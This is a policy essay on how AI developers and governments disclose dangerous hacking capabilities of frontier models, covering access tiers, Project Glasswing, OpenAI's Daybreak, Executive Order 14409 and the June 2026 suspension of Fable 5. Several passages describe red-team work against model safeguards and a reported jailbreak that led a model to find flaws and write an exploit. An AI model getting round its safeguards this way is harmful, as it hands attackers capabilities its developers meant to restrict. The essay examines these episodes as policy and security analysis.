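A developer has to decide both whom to notify and how much to give them. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as a password needs a warning that a model can imitate voices, but it doesn't need access to the model. A company whose browser contains hundreds of undiscovered flaws needs more than a warning that a model could find them, because its engineers still wouldn't know where to look.

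### From a warning to full use

A warning suits organisations that already know their weaknesses. A water company, for example, can replace old control equipment sooner without seeing what the model could do to it. If the warning leaks, outsiders learn that the capability exists, which the developer usually plans to announce anyway.

A report of specific flaws goes to whoever maintains the product, as in ordinary software disclosure. In early 2026 Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other important equipment. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it without needing to use the model. But Anthropic can only report flaws in code it can see, and many companies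 keep their code private.

Under supervised use, the recipient gets the model's results but can't give it instructions. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5, a later model, through a scanning service called Claude Security. The service checks code the customer owns and lists flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying that this gives defenders the capability "without exposing the model itself".

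A recipient with full use of the model can write its own instructions and keep the model working on a problem for weeks. It could also use the model to search a competitor's product for flaws. A leaked report about one browser endangers that browser's users, whereas a dishonest user of the model can look for flaws in any program he can get a copy of. The developer can, however, monitor an account and close it, while nobody can take back a report.

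### A coordinator between finders and defenders

Someone who finds a software flaw and doesn't know whom to tell can report it to CERT/CC. In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a similar office for AI as part of a scheme called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and campaign groups while designing the scheme.

The process begins with a finder, which may be one of the developer's own testers, an outside firm, a government laboratory or an independent researcher. The finder sends the evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator's staff work out what kind of danger the report describes and how serious it is, then pass the report to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. That agency leads a working group of defenders, which may include AI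 companies, cloud providers and DNA manufacturers. The group checks the finding and prepares countermeasures, and the scheme aims to give it as much time as possible before the public learns of the finding.

The researchers thought the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They wanted Congress to require the most advanced developers to report, because companies had reasons to keep quiet. A company that told the government might lose trade secrets through a leak, and companies feared that comparing results with one another might break antitrust law.

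The researchers worked through an imaginary case. Partway through training, a developer finds that its new model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect such systems. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens its security to prevent theft of the model. Government agencies then work with the developer to look for flaws in several sectors, and operators patch the flaws the model finds. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model and attacks American infrastructure, but achieves very little.

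This story depends almost entirely on that year. The defenders gain little if the hostile state needs only two months, or if operators take eighteen months to install the patches. A year was a reasonable guess for how long rivals would need. In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI was quicker, announcing on 1 September that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The assumption that operators would patch in time looks more doubtful, since Anthropic already regarded checking, reporting and fixing the flaws as the bottleneck.

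Parts of the scheme now exist in a different form. Developers test for dangerous abilities before release, and Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with US officials when it announced the model. Many defenders have had early access. But in April 2026 Anthropic chose the recipients itself, because there was no separate coordinator to do so. It suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might be best placed to do this work in the medium term.

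A public coordinator could compare reports from several developers and notice that three of them had reached the same capability in the same month. It would also be easier to hold accountable than a company if it left someone out. But a company can decide faster whom to notify, and it knows its own model better than any agency does.

### Matching access to the defender

Even with a good coordinator, someone must still decide which organisations may use the model. A framework published in June 2025 addresses that decision for models that can hack. Its central idea is differential access, which means arranging access so that it helps defenders more than attackers. The developer can use one of three approaches or combine them.

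| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The abilities are modest, or open models already have them | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | The developer has little control over misuse |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or high | Users in tiers, with fewer restrictions for those who pass stricter checks | Checks take time and tend to favour large organisations |
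| Deny by default | The model could give a small group the powers of a state | A few selected defenders, under constant monitoring | Most defenders go without |

To decide whom to notify and what access to give them, the developer first compares the model's skills with those of people. The UK's AI Security Institute has a suitable scale, from 0 for no skill, through 3 for someone with several years in the profession, to 6 for a well-resourced state. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at avoiding detection and 5 at finding flaws is rated 5.

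The developer then sets a goal and lists the defenders who could achieve it. It ranks them by how much depends on them and by how well they could use the model and keep it secure. Companies that rank high on both, such as the makers of operating systems, are "keystone defenders" and come first. Power and water operators also get priority, although many lack the staff to run such a tool. Independent security researchers come next because, although little depends on any one of them, they find flaws in widely used software.

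Suppose a developer has a level 5 model and wants to fix the controllers in water-treatment plants before criminals get a similar model. Level 5 is a reason to deny access by default. If a few manufacturers make most of the controllers, the developer can give each of them full use of the model, because patching one product protects many plants. Most plants have no controller code of their own to scan, and few have a security team, so they would do better to have a security firm use the model on their behalf. If the developer's goal were to make infrastructure safer in general, almost anyone could argue that they should have access.

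The framework is less convincing about the organisations that need the most help. It gives priority to operators that often don't meet a basic standard of security, but reserves advanced access for those that do. A developer can avoid most of this conflict by giving poorly secured organisations results and assistance instead of the model. That still leaves an "offensive overhang", the framework's term for a period in which states and thieves may have powerful tools that most defenders lack. The overhang matters more the longer a developer denies access by default.

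### How Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners

Anthropic came close to denying access by default when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had no plans for a general release and instead set up Project Glasswing with eleven partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the Linux Foundation; and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks when it was announced.

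Anthropic explained that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can reach. The 2025 framework uses much the same reasoning, and its examples of keystone defenders include seven of the eleven launch partners, or products they maintain. JPMorganChase differs from the other partners because companies don't generally build their products on a bank's software.

Partners could scan their own programs and open-source ones. Anthropic promised the group up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic would publish within 90 days what it had learned. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security.

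Other companies spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries that had previously had little representation. Each had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not specify. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

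Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Reach is a sensible criterion for picking the first 200 recipients because it favours suppliers whose repairs reach everyone downstream. But it works against local operators. A water company with two million customers could never come near that figure, although a failure there might kill people. Anthropic knew that 200 was far too few, and estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

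Anthropic intends the October version of its verification programme to reach many more security workers. Anyone with a paid account can read the conditions and apply. The company's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
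| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of their face. The higher tiers require background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify if it has existed for a year and has two certified testers. By default, Anthropic records what users do, and approval covers work on the user's own systems. A firm needs separate permission to serve clients, who may not prompt the model themselves.

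Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and Anthropic advises that most operators of critical infrastructure don't need it. But existing Glasswing members move into that tier, so an organisation that Anthropic picked in the spring may have more access than a similar one that applied in October.

### How OpenAI's programme differs

OpenAI began by giving access to individuals. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked people's identities automatically and then relaxed some of the safeguards that block security work. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing, it announced that it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those willing to undergo further checks could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests.

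OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that nobody should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that objective checks should decide this as far as possible. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

In May OpenAI brought this work together under the name Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* contrasted with the "tightly restricted" Mythos. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the ordinary models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's own test of the most aggressive work, with requests such as getting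 past a login or building a chain of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests, the same model in Daybreak Blue with 2.0%, and the special model in Daybreak Red with 95.0%. OpenAI was therefore still fairly restrictive about who received the most dangerous abilities.

OpenAI became more cautious with Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary customers could expect the model within days of its debut on 3 September. At first, however, only a small group of testers had full use of its hacking capabilities. They included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved.

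OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards each other, and both now manage access in tiers. OpenAI turned to a small private list when its model became dangerous enough, and Anthropic opened applications to individuals once it had better safeguards. OpenAI's principle of objective checks is attractive, but an identity check gives little indication of what someone will do. It may be enough for a model that rarely helps with attacks, but if a model complies with 95% of such requests, the developer also needs to know the applicant's work and keep monitoring the account.

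### The case for public rules

Comcast specialists writing for Aspen Digital object to leaving these choices to developers and propose a public system called Responsible Advanced Access. A single company, they argue, can't know all the equipment that different industries use, so it will miss whole areas. Organisations that it leaves out have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections, while competitors with access gain an advantage. Developers may also release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, because nobody is coordinating the sequence.

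The authors have an interest in this because Comcast runs communications networks. But Anthropic acknowledged in June that communications was among the industries its first group had not represented well, which supports their point about gaps.

Their proposal consists mainly of five questions that the public should be able to answer about any early-access programme. The public documents on Glasswing and its successor are enough to answer each one at least partly.

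*Who is eligible?* In April Anthropic described the sort of organisation it had chosen but gave no criteria that an outsider could apply. Only open-source maintainers had a published way to ask for access. Anthropic added the estimate of 100 million people in June and published detailed conditions for each tier in October, so a company can now tell roughly whether it qualifies. Outsiders still don't know why Anthropic chose the original 50 over similar organisations.

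At first, participants had to use the model for defence and share lessons where they could, which is hard to enforce. The October rules are much more exact about security and permitted work. They don't oblige a participant to share what it learns with the rest of its industry, a requirement the Comcast paper supports.

Anthropic widened access in stages. It went from about 50 organisations to about 200, then offered scans with Mythos 5, then opened the verification tiers. In June it named its next priorities as essential infrastructure, important open-source projects and safety testers. It gave no dates, and said that wider release would depend on safeguards that nobody had yet developed. Leaving out dates seems fair, since any date would have been a guess.

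Anthropic brings the participants together, with some involvement from the US government. The Comcast paper proposes using existing bodies instead, such as the councils through which American industries already coordinate security with federal agencies. Anthropic has suggested something similar, an independent body, but its October programme still runs through its own website.

Anthropic also makes and enforces the rules. It bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things, and can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic describes no way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

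By October, Glasswing's successor had met the demand for visible conditions much better than the demand for shared control. The Comcast paper also raises the question of who will pay. Credits cover the use of the model, but an operator that learns of 500 flaws in one month must also find engineers to fix them. The paper predicts that governments will have to help with the cost, as they sometimes have in ordinary software security.

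Their worry about competition applies to some companies more than others. If Microsoft uses the model to repair Windows, every customer benefits, including other software companies. If a bank uses it to secure its own systems, its rivals and their customers get nothing. A security company is in between, because it protects many clients but can also advertise access that smaller firms lack. A developer that cares about fairness should favor suppliers like Microsoft at first. When it admits a company that mainly protects itself, it should offer comparable companies the same terms soon afterwards.

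The Linux distributors' mailing list handles the same problem more bluntly. It bans members from giving customers early fixes, so membership brings little commercial advantage. Anthropic's announcements of April and June set no such limit on partners. Copying the rule would be a mistake for most flaws in a partner's own product, because users would wait longer for a patch just to keep the partner from gaining an advantage over competitors.

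Developers have a commercial interest in who gets early access. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue. A company that chooses which organizations get early access for defense is also choosing among its future customers. This is a good reason to publish the selection criteria, though it doesn't prove that either company chose badly.

### More recipients and more leaks

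Developers respond to calls for wider access by arguing that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Intel defended its secrecy over Meltdown in this way. They are right that the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 50 recipients, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000.

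The true rate may be much lower, judging by how few leaks Manion reported from CERT/CC's cases. Recipients also differ in how careful they are, so adding one careless recipient could increase the risk more than adding a hundred careful ones.

The danger of a leak also depends on what leaks. A detailed report of an unpatched flaw is dangerous as soon as it gets out. Stolen access to a hosted model is dangerous too, but only until the developer notices and closes the account. The argument is therefore strongest for reports, which the developer should send only to the people needed to fix the flaw. For model access, it is a reason to check and monitor users, as both companies do. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, ten times as many organisations as Glasswing had in June. Most presumably didn't have the most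 permissive models.

The risk of leaks doesn't justify keeping the selection criteria private. Anthropic could have published its reasons for choosing 50 organisations without giving access to any more. Publishing a list of partners carries a small risk, because criminals could use it to decide whose accounts to steal, but a developer can explain how it chooses partners without naming them all. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in April, when it named eleven partners and explained little about the rest.

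### Small maintainers, foreign operators and the public

Many programs depend on small open-source projects, which are easy to overlook because they have no sales department and nobody to lobby AI developers. In April, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two security initiatives through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Individual maintainers could ask for the model through a separate open-source programme, and since October they have been able to apply for Defense Access. The identity check will put off some of them, because open-source developers often prefer to work under a pseudonym.

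Volunteer maintainers may need help patching flaws more than they need access. Someone who maintains a program in the evenings gains little from a tool that finds another 200 flaws. The Next Web (2026) reported that Glasswing had found flaws faster than people could patch them, and linked this to Anthropic's decision in August to provide $35 million in credits for open-source security. Some of the credits are for patching flaws in widely used projects, and some are for automating the work so that other projects can copy it.

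OpenAI's scheme for such projects, Patch the Planet, sends maintainers a tested patch along with the problem. Specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits check what the models find and help develop the patch, and the maintainer decides whether to use it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 65 projects under review, 1,885 issues and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. An acceptance rate of about two-thirds is encouraging. Nearly two-thirds of the issues had no patch yet, though some may have been duplicates or false alarms.

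Local public services have a similar shortage of staff. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be spent over about six months. It will give priority to groups including water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It is also training public bodies through a centre that already shares threat information with thousands of them. The commitment covers many of the organisations that a test based on 100 million people leaves out, and OpenAI treats training as part of access. However, OpenAI is starting with the United States and intends to include partner countries later.

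A foreign operator's protection depends largely on whose software it runs. A hospital in Kenya that uses Windows gets Microsoft's patches at the same time as a hospital in Ohio. If it also uses a records system from a local company, nobody in either programme might ever examine that code. The local company could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but it would have to know about the programme, and the highest tier requires a review in which a foreign government takes part. Anthropic intends to extend Glasswing much further abroad, but it has also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so operators in other countries can reasonably doubt that they will get access early.

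The 2024 scheme offers these operators another way to receive a warning. A government that learns of a capability could warn other governments whose countries might be affected, either directly or through existing groups that control dangerous exports. Warnings are much easier to share across borders than models are. A national emergency response team could then contact the local company, which a laboratory in San Francisco is unlikely to have heard of.

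The largest group is people who would suffer from an attack but can't patch anything, such as the hospital's patients and the owners of old routers that manufacturers no longer update. None of them counts as a defender under the 2024 scheme or the 2025 framework, because both require defenders to be able to act. Telling millions of people in confidence would also be impossible.

Owners of devices such as home routers rely mostly on others to protect them, so developers should consider whom each potential recipient protects. If a router manufacturer wants early access, the developer could ask it to fix models it no longer sells, at least while many people still use them. If the manufacturer refuses, owners need a public notice listing the routers to replace. Publication should not wait for a patch, because none is planned.

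## Giving governments notice before release

In 2017, Intel and its partners left the US government's computer emergency team out of the Meltdown embargo. By 2026, the leading AI developers were showing new models to US agencies before almost any customer saw them. Like banks, government agencies have systems to defend, but some of them also break into other people's systems. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could force a model off the market three days after its release.

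### What agencies do with the time

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, is one of the US government's main testers of AI models. According to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, CAISI announced agreements on 5 May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Anthropic had worked with US agencies on similar tests for nearly two years. Developers take part in this testing by agreement, since no federal law requires it.

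Testers measure what the model can do and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards. In the weeks before Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms joined the company's staff in attacking the safeguards. They spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

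Tests like these help officials decide how worried to be, but neither the tests nor a written assessment protects anyone until someone acts on the results. An agency that learns before release that a model can break into a common type of server could update its own servers, warn hospitals that use the same type, or ask the developer for a stronger filter.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

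President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has one part about defending American systems and another about new models.

The part about models gave the Treasury, the NSA and the infrastructure security agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model is over the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

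Only hacking ability counts towards the designation. A model that could redesign toxins to evade DNA screening, or imitate any voice from a few seconds of audio, would not be covered unless it could also hack. Developers may still show such a model to CAISI, but the order includes no procedure for doing so.

The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and use. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners itself in April, so this last provision gave officials a say in such decisions.

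The part about defence tells agencies to strengthen their own systems and to help others get security tools, including, where appropriate, covered models for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators cooperate voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate software scans, confirm any flaws found, and decide which patches are most urgent.

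CERT/CC does similar work for ordinary software flaws. The coordinator that policy researchers proposed in 2024 would have collected reports of dangerous capabilities, whereas the clearinghouse handles software flaws. The clearinghouse's weak point is the NSA's involvement, because the agency uses flaws to spy as well as fixing them, and the order doesn't explicitly require every flaw to be passed on to the vendor.

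The order also states that nothing in its section on models authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the president could not have created such a system anyway without authority from a statute. But the clause limits only that section. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days later.

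### Thirty days before which release?

The order clearly gives the government up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner too. The period therefore ends when the first of the other partners get the model, which may be well before general release. Press accounts differ on this point, with Fortune putting the 30 days before "broader release" and California Insider before "a full public release".

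The law firm Fenwick reads the order the same way, noting in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days. The confusion may have started with the White House's fact sheet, which Gao Ya (2026), in a report for the Chinese business site Yicai, summarises as giving the government and the partners a combined total of up to 30 days before public release. An unsigned May draft may also have contributed, since Gizmodo described it as allowing access up to 90 days before wider release.

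Suppose a developer gives agencies a covered model on 1 March and they use all 30 days, so partners get it on 31 March. If the partners need six weeks to find and patch the worst flaws, general release comes on 12 May. On the other reading, the partners could have started on 1 March alongside the government, and everyone would have had the model by the end of March.

So the order makes the defenders wait too, and a browser company can't start searching its code until officials have decided how dangerous the model is. But the government can object to a partner before that partner has the model. Thirty days is a maximum, and agencies that finish in a week have no reason to keep the partners waiting. The order sets no length for the partners' own period.

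### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

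The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

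If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but it named the models it had tested, so others with access to the report could check the result. CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that officials also worried that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a concern about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A ban on foreign users would not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak. The ban makes more sense as a response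 to concern about a foreign partner's links to China, and Anthropic's tests have no bearing on that concern.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before release and expected that it might have to stagger the launch. On 26 June it released the model to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government, which was stricter than it had anticipated, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

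The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on Fable 5, and on 1 July Anthropic restored it to users worldwide, 19 days after turning it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

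On 7 July, OpenAI got permission for a broad launch, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview. The sequence roughly matched the one in the order, with about a month for the government and then a short period for partners, although the framework did not exist yet.

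Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5 and still lost the model three days after release. Early testing could not prevent this, because the two sides had never agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Software specialists have standard scores for the severity of a flaw. Anthropic has since begun drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

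- gave users abilities well beyond those of existing tools;
- worked for many kinds of attack;
- took little effort to turn into a real attack;
- was easy for others to find.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A score would have given officials and the company something specific to disagree about, though it would not have settled the worry about China.

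Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies more access before "broad release", with help from its own engineers. That is less than the order envisages, since partners could already be using the model when the agencies get this access.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August. The order makes the benchmark secret but does not classify the framework, so the administration chose not to publish it. The day before the meeting, the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

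Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. The model stays in a high-security environment for 30 days, during which few employees may use it and detailed logs record who does. Several agencies share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, because an early version might behave very differently from the final one.

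Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Once people have downloaded the weights, a developer can't turn the model off as Anthropic did in June, so the period before release is the government's only chance to ask for changes. The exemption has some practical basis, since many open models are less capable and a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to send its next model to the NSA. But it would also exempt an American company that planned to publish the weights of a very capable model, which is the case where review would be most useful.

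The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, listed what remained unknown. The organisation Protect Democracy had sued for records under freedom of information law and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly".

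Outsiders therefore can't tell how the government applied the framework to the models released in the autumn. The US government was among the first testers with full use of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra in September, and since October it has reviewed applications for Anthropic's highest tier of access jointly with the company. These are signs of cooperation and fit the order's plan for choosing partners together, but they don't show whether the NSA designated a particular model, how many of the 30 days it used, or whether it asked for changes.

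### Voluntary review or licensing?

Officials defend the restrictions as a quick response to a real danger. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A government that suspects a hostile state of using such a model can't wait for Congress to pass a law. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the department had resolved its concerns in two weeks while protecting the country's lead in AI. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the current arrangement, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

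OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but did not want them to become the long-term default. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* argues that the limits keep the best tools from defenders, among others, and presents the preview as the fastest route to a broad release. In OpenAI's tests, the model found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack by itself. If those results are right, there was less reason to hold back GPT-5.6 than Mythos 5. Thousands of security workers in OpenAI's own programme had to wait while about 20 companies used the model. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, objected for a different reason, warning that restricting American models would undercut the strategy for winning the global AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

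Conner, who also works for the Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system and makes his fullest argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No law limits these decisions, and after June every developer knows what a refusal might lead to. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes much the same view of the order.

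The description is close to literal for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "a license will no longer be required" to give the model to the listed institutions, so Anthropic had until then needed a license to give it to their foreign staff. The description fits GPT-5.6 less clearly, because OpenAI agreed to a request. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company that knew this could reasonably doubt that its review was optional.

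Conner thinks the directive starkly contradicts the order's clause against licensing. The directive contradicts the spirit of the clause, but probably not its wording, which covers only the order's own section on models. The clause therefore gives developers little protection. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Conner imagines an administration that makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the other party's. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules the public might never find out if it did. He would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the administration had to disclose the decision and courts could review it. Anthropic similarly repeated on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block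 unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Smaller companies have a more practical complaint, because the White House generally left out small and open-source developers when it showed the framework to a selected group in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing it.

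The review would change little for most small developers, since their models are far below the threshold. Those catching up with the leaders have more to lose, because they can't plan a release date without knowing whether their model will be reviewed. Security firms that want to become trusted partners are also at a disadvantage, because rivals with early access can offer customers a better service and nobody outside the process knows how to qualify.

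*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes two changes. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already work with classified material and take no money from the developers. The standards agency NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

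The outside assessors would help catch technical errors, such as labelling an exploit dangerous when much weaker models can also write it. They would do less to prevent political misuse, because agencies would still make the final decision and the Defense Department funds several of the centres. Their work would also take up some of the 30 days, though Liu thinks this is manageable. Publishing the criteria for partners would cost almost nothing and would address much of the small firms' complaint.

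There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might give attackers ideas. But developers don't need to see the tests to know whether a review is likely. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would keep the tests classified but add a public screen based on computing power or broad capabilities, much as export rules for computer chips use public measures such as processor speed.

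In software security, CERT/CC publishes its 45-day policy and its exceptions while keeping the reports private, and the Linux distributors' list makes its rules public but not its embargoed messages. The White House could similarly publish who may join, how long each stage lasts, what agencies may do with a model and how a developer can object, and keep only the tests and results private. The limits on use matter particularly because the NSA gets the model before any private defender does. The order calls for such limits, but the public can't see whether they prevent the agency from using the model to attack someone.

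### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union and two American states instead bind developers through published laws. None requires a developer to give the government a model and wait before releasing it.

| Rule | Must the developer notify the government before release? | What the government or public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No, the process is voluntary | Access to the model for up to 30 days before partners get it |
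| EU AI Act | Usually yes in effect, because the duty depends on training | Notice that a model has reached a computing threshold; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | No general duty, but large developers report on risks from internal use | A published safety framework and a report on each new model; incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |

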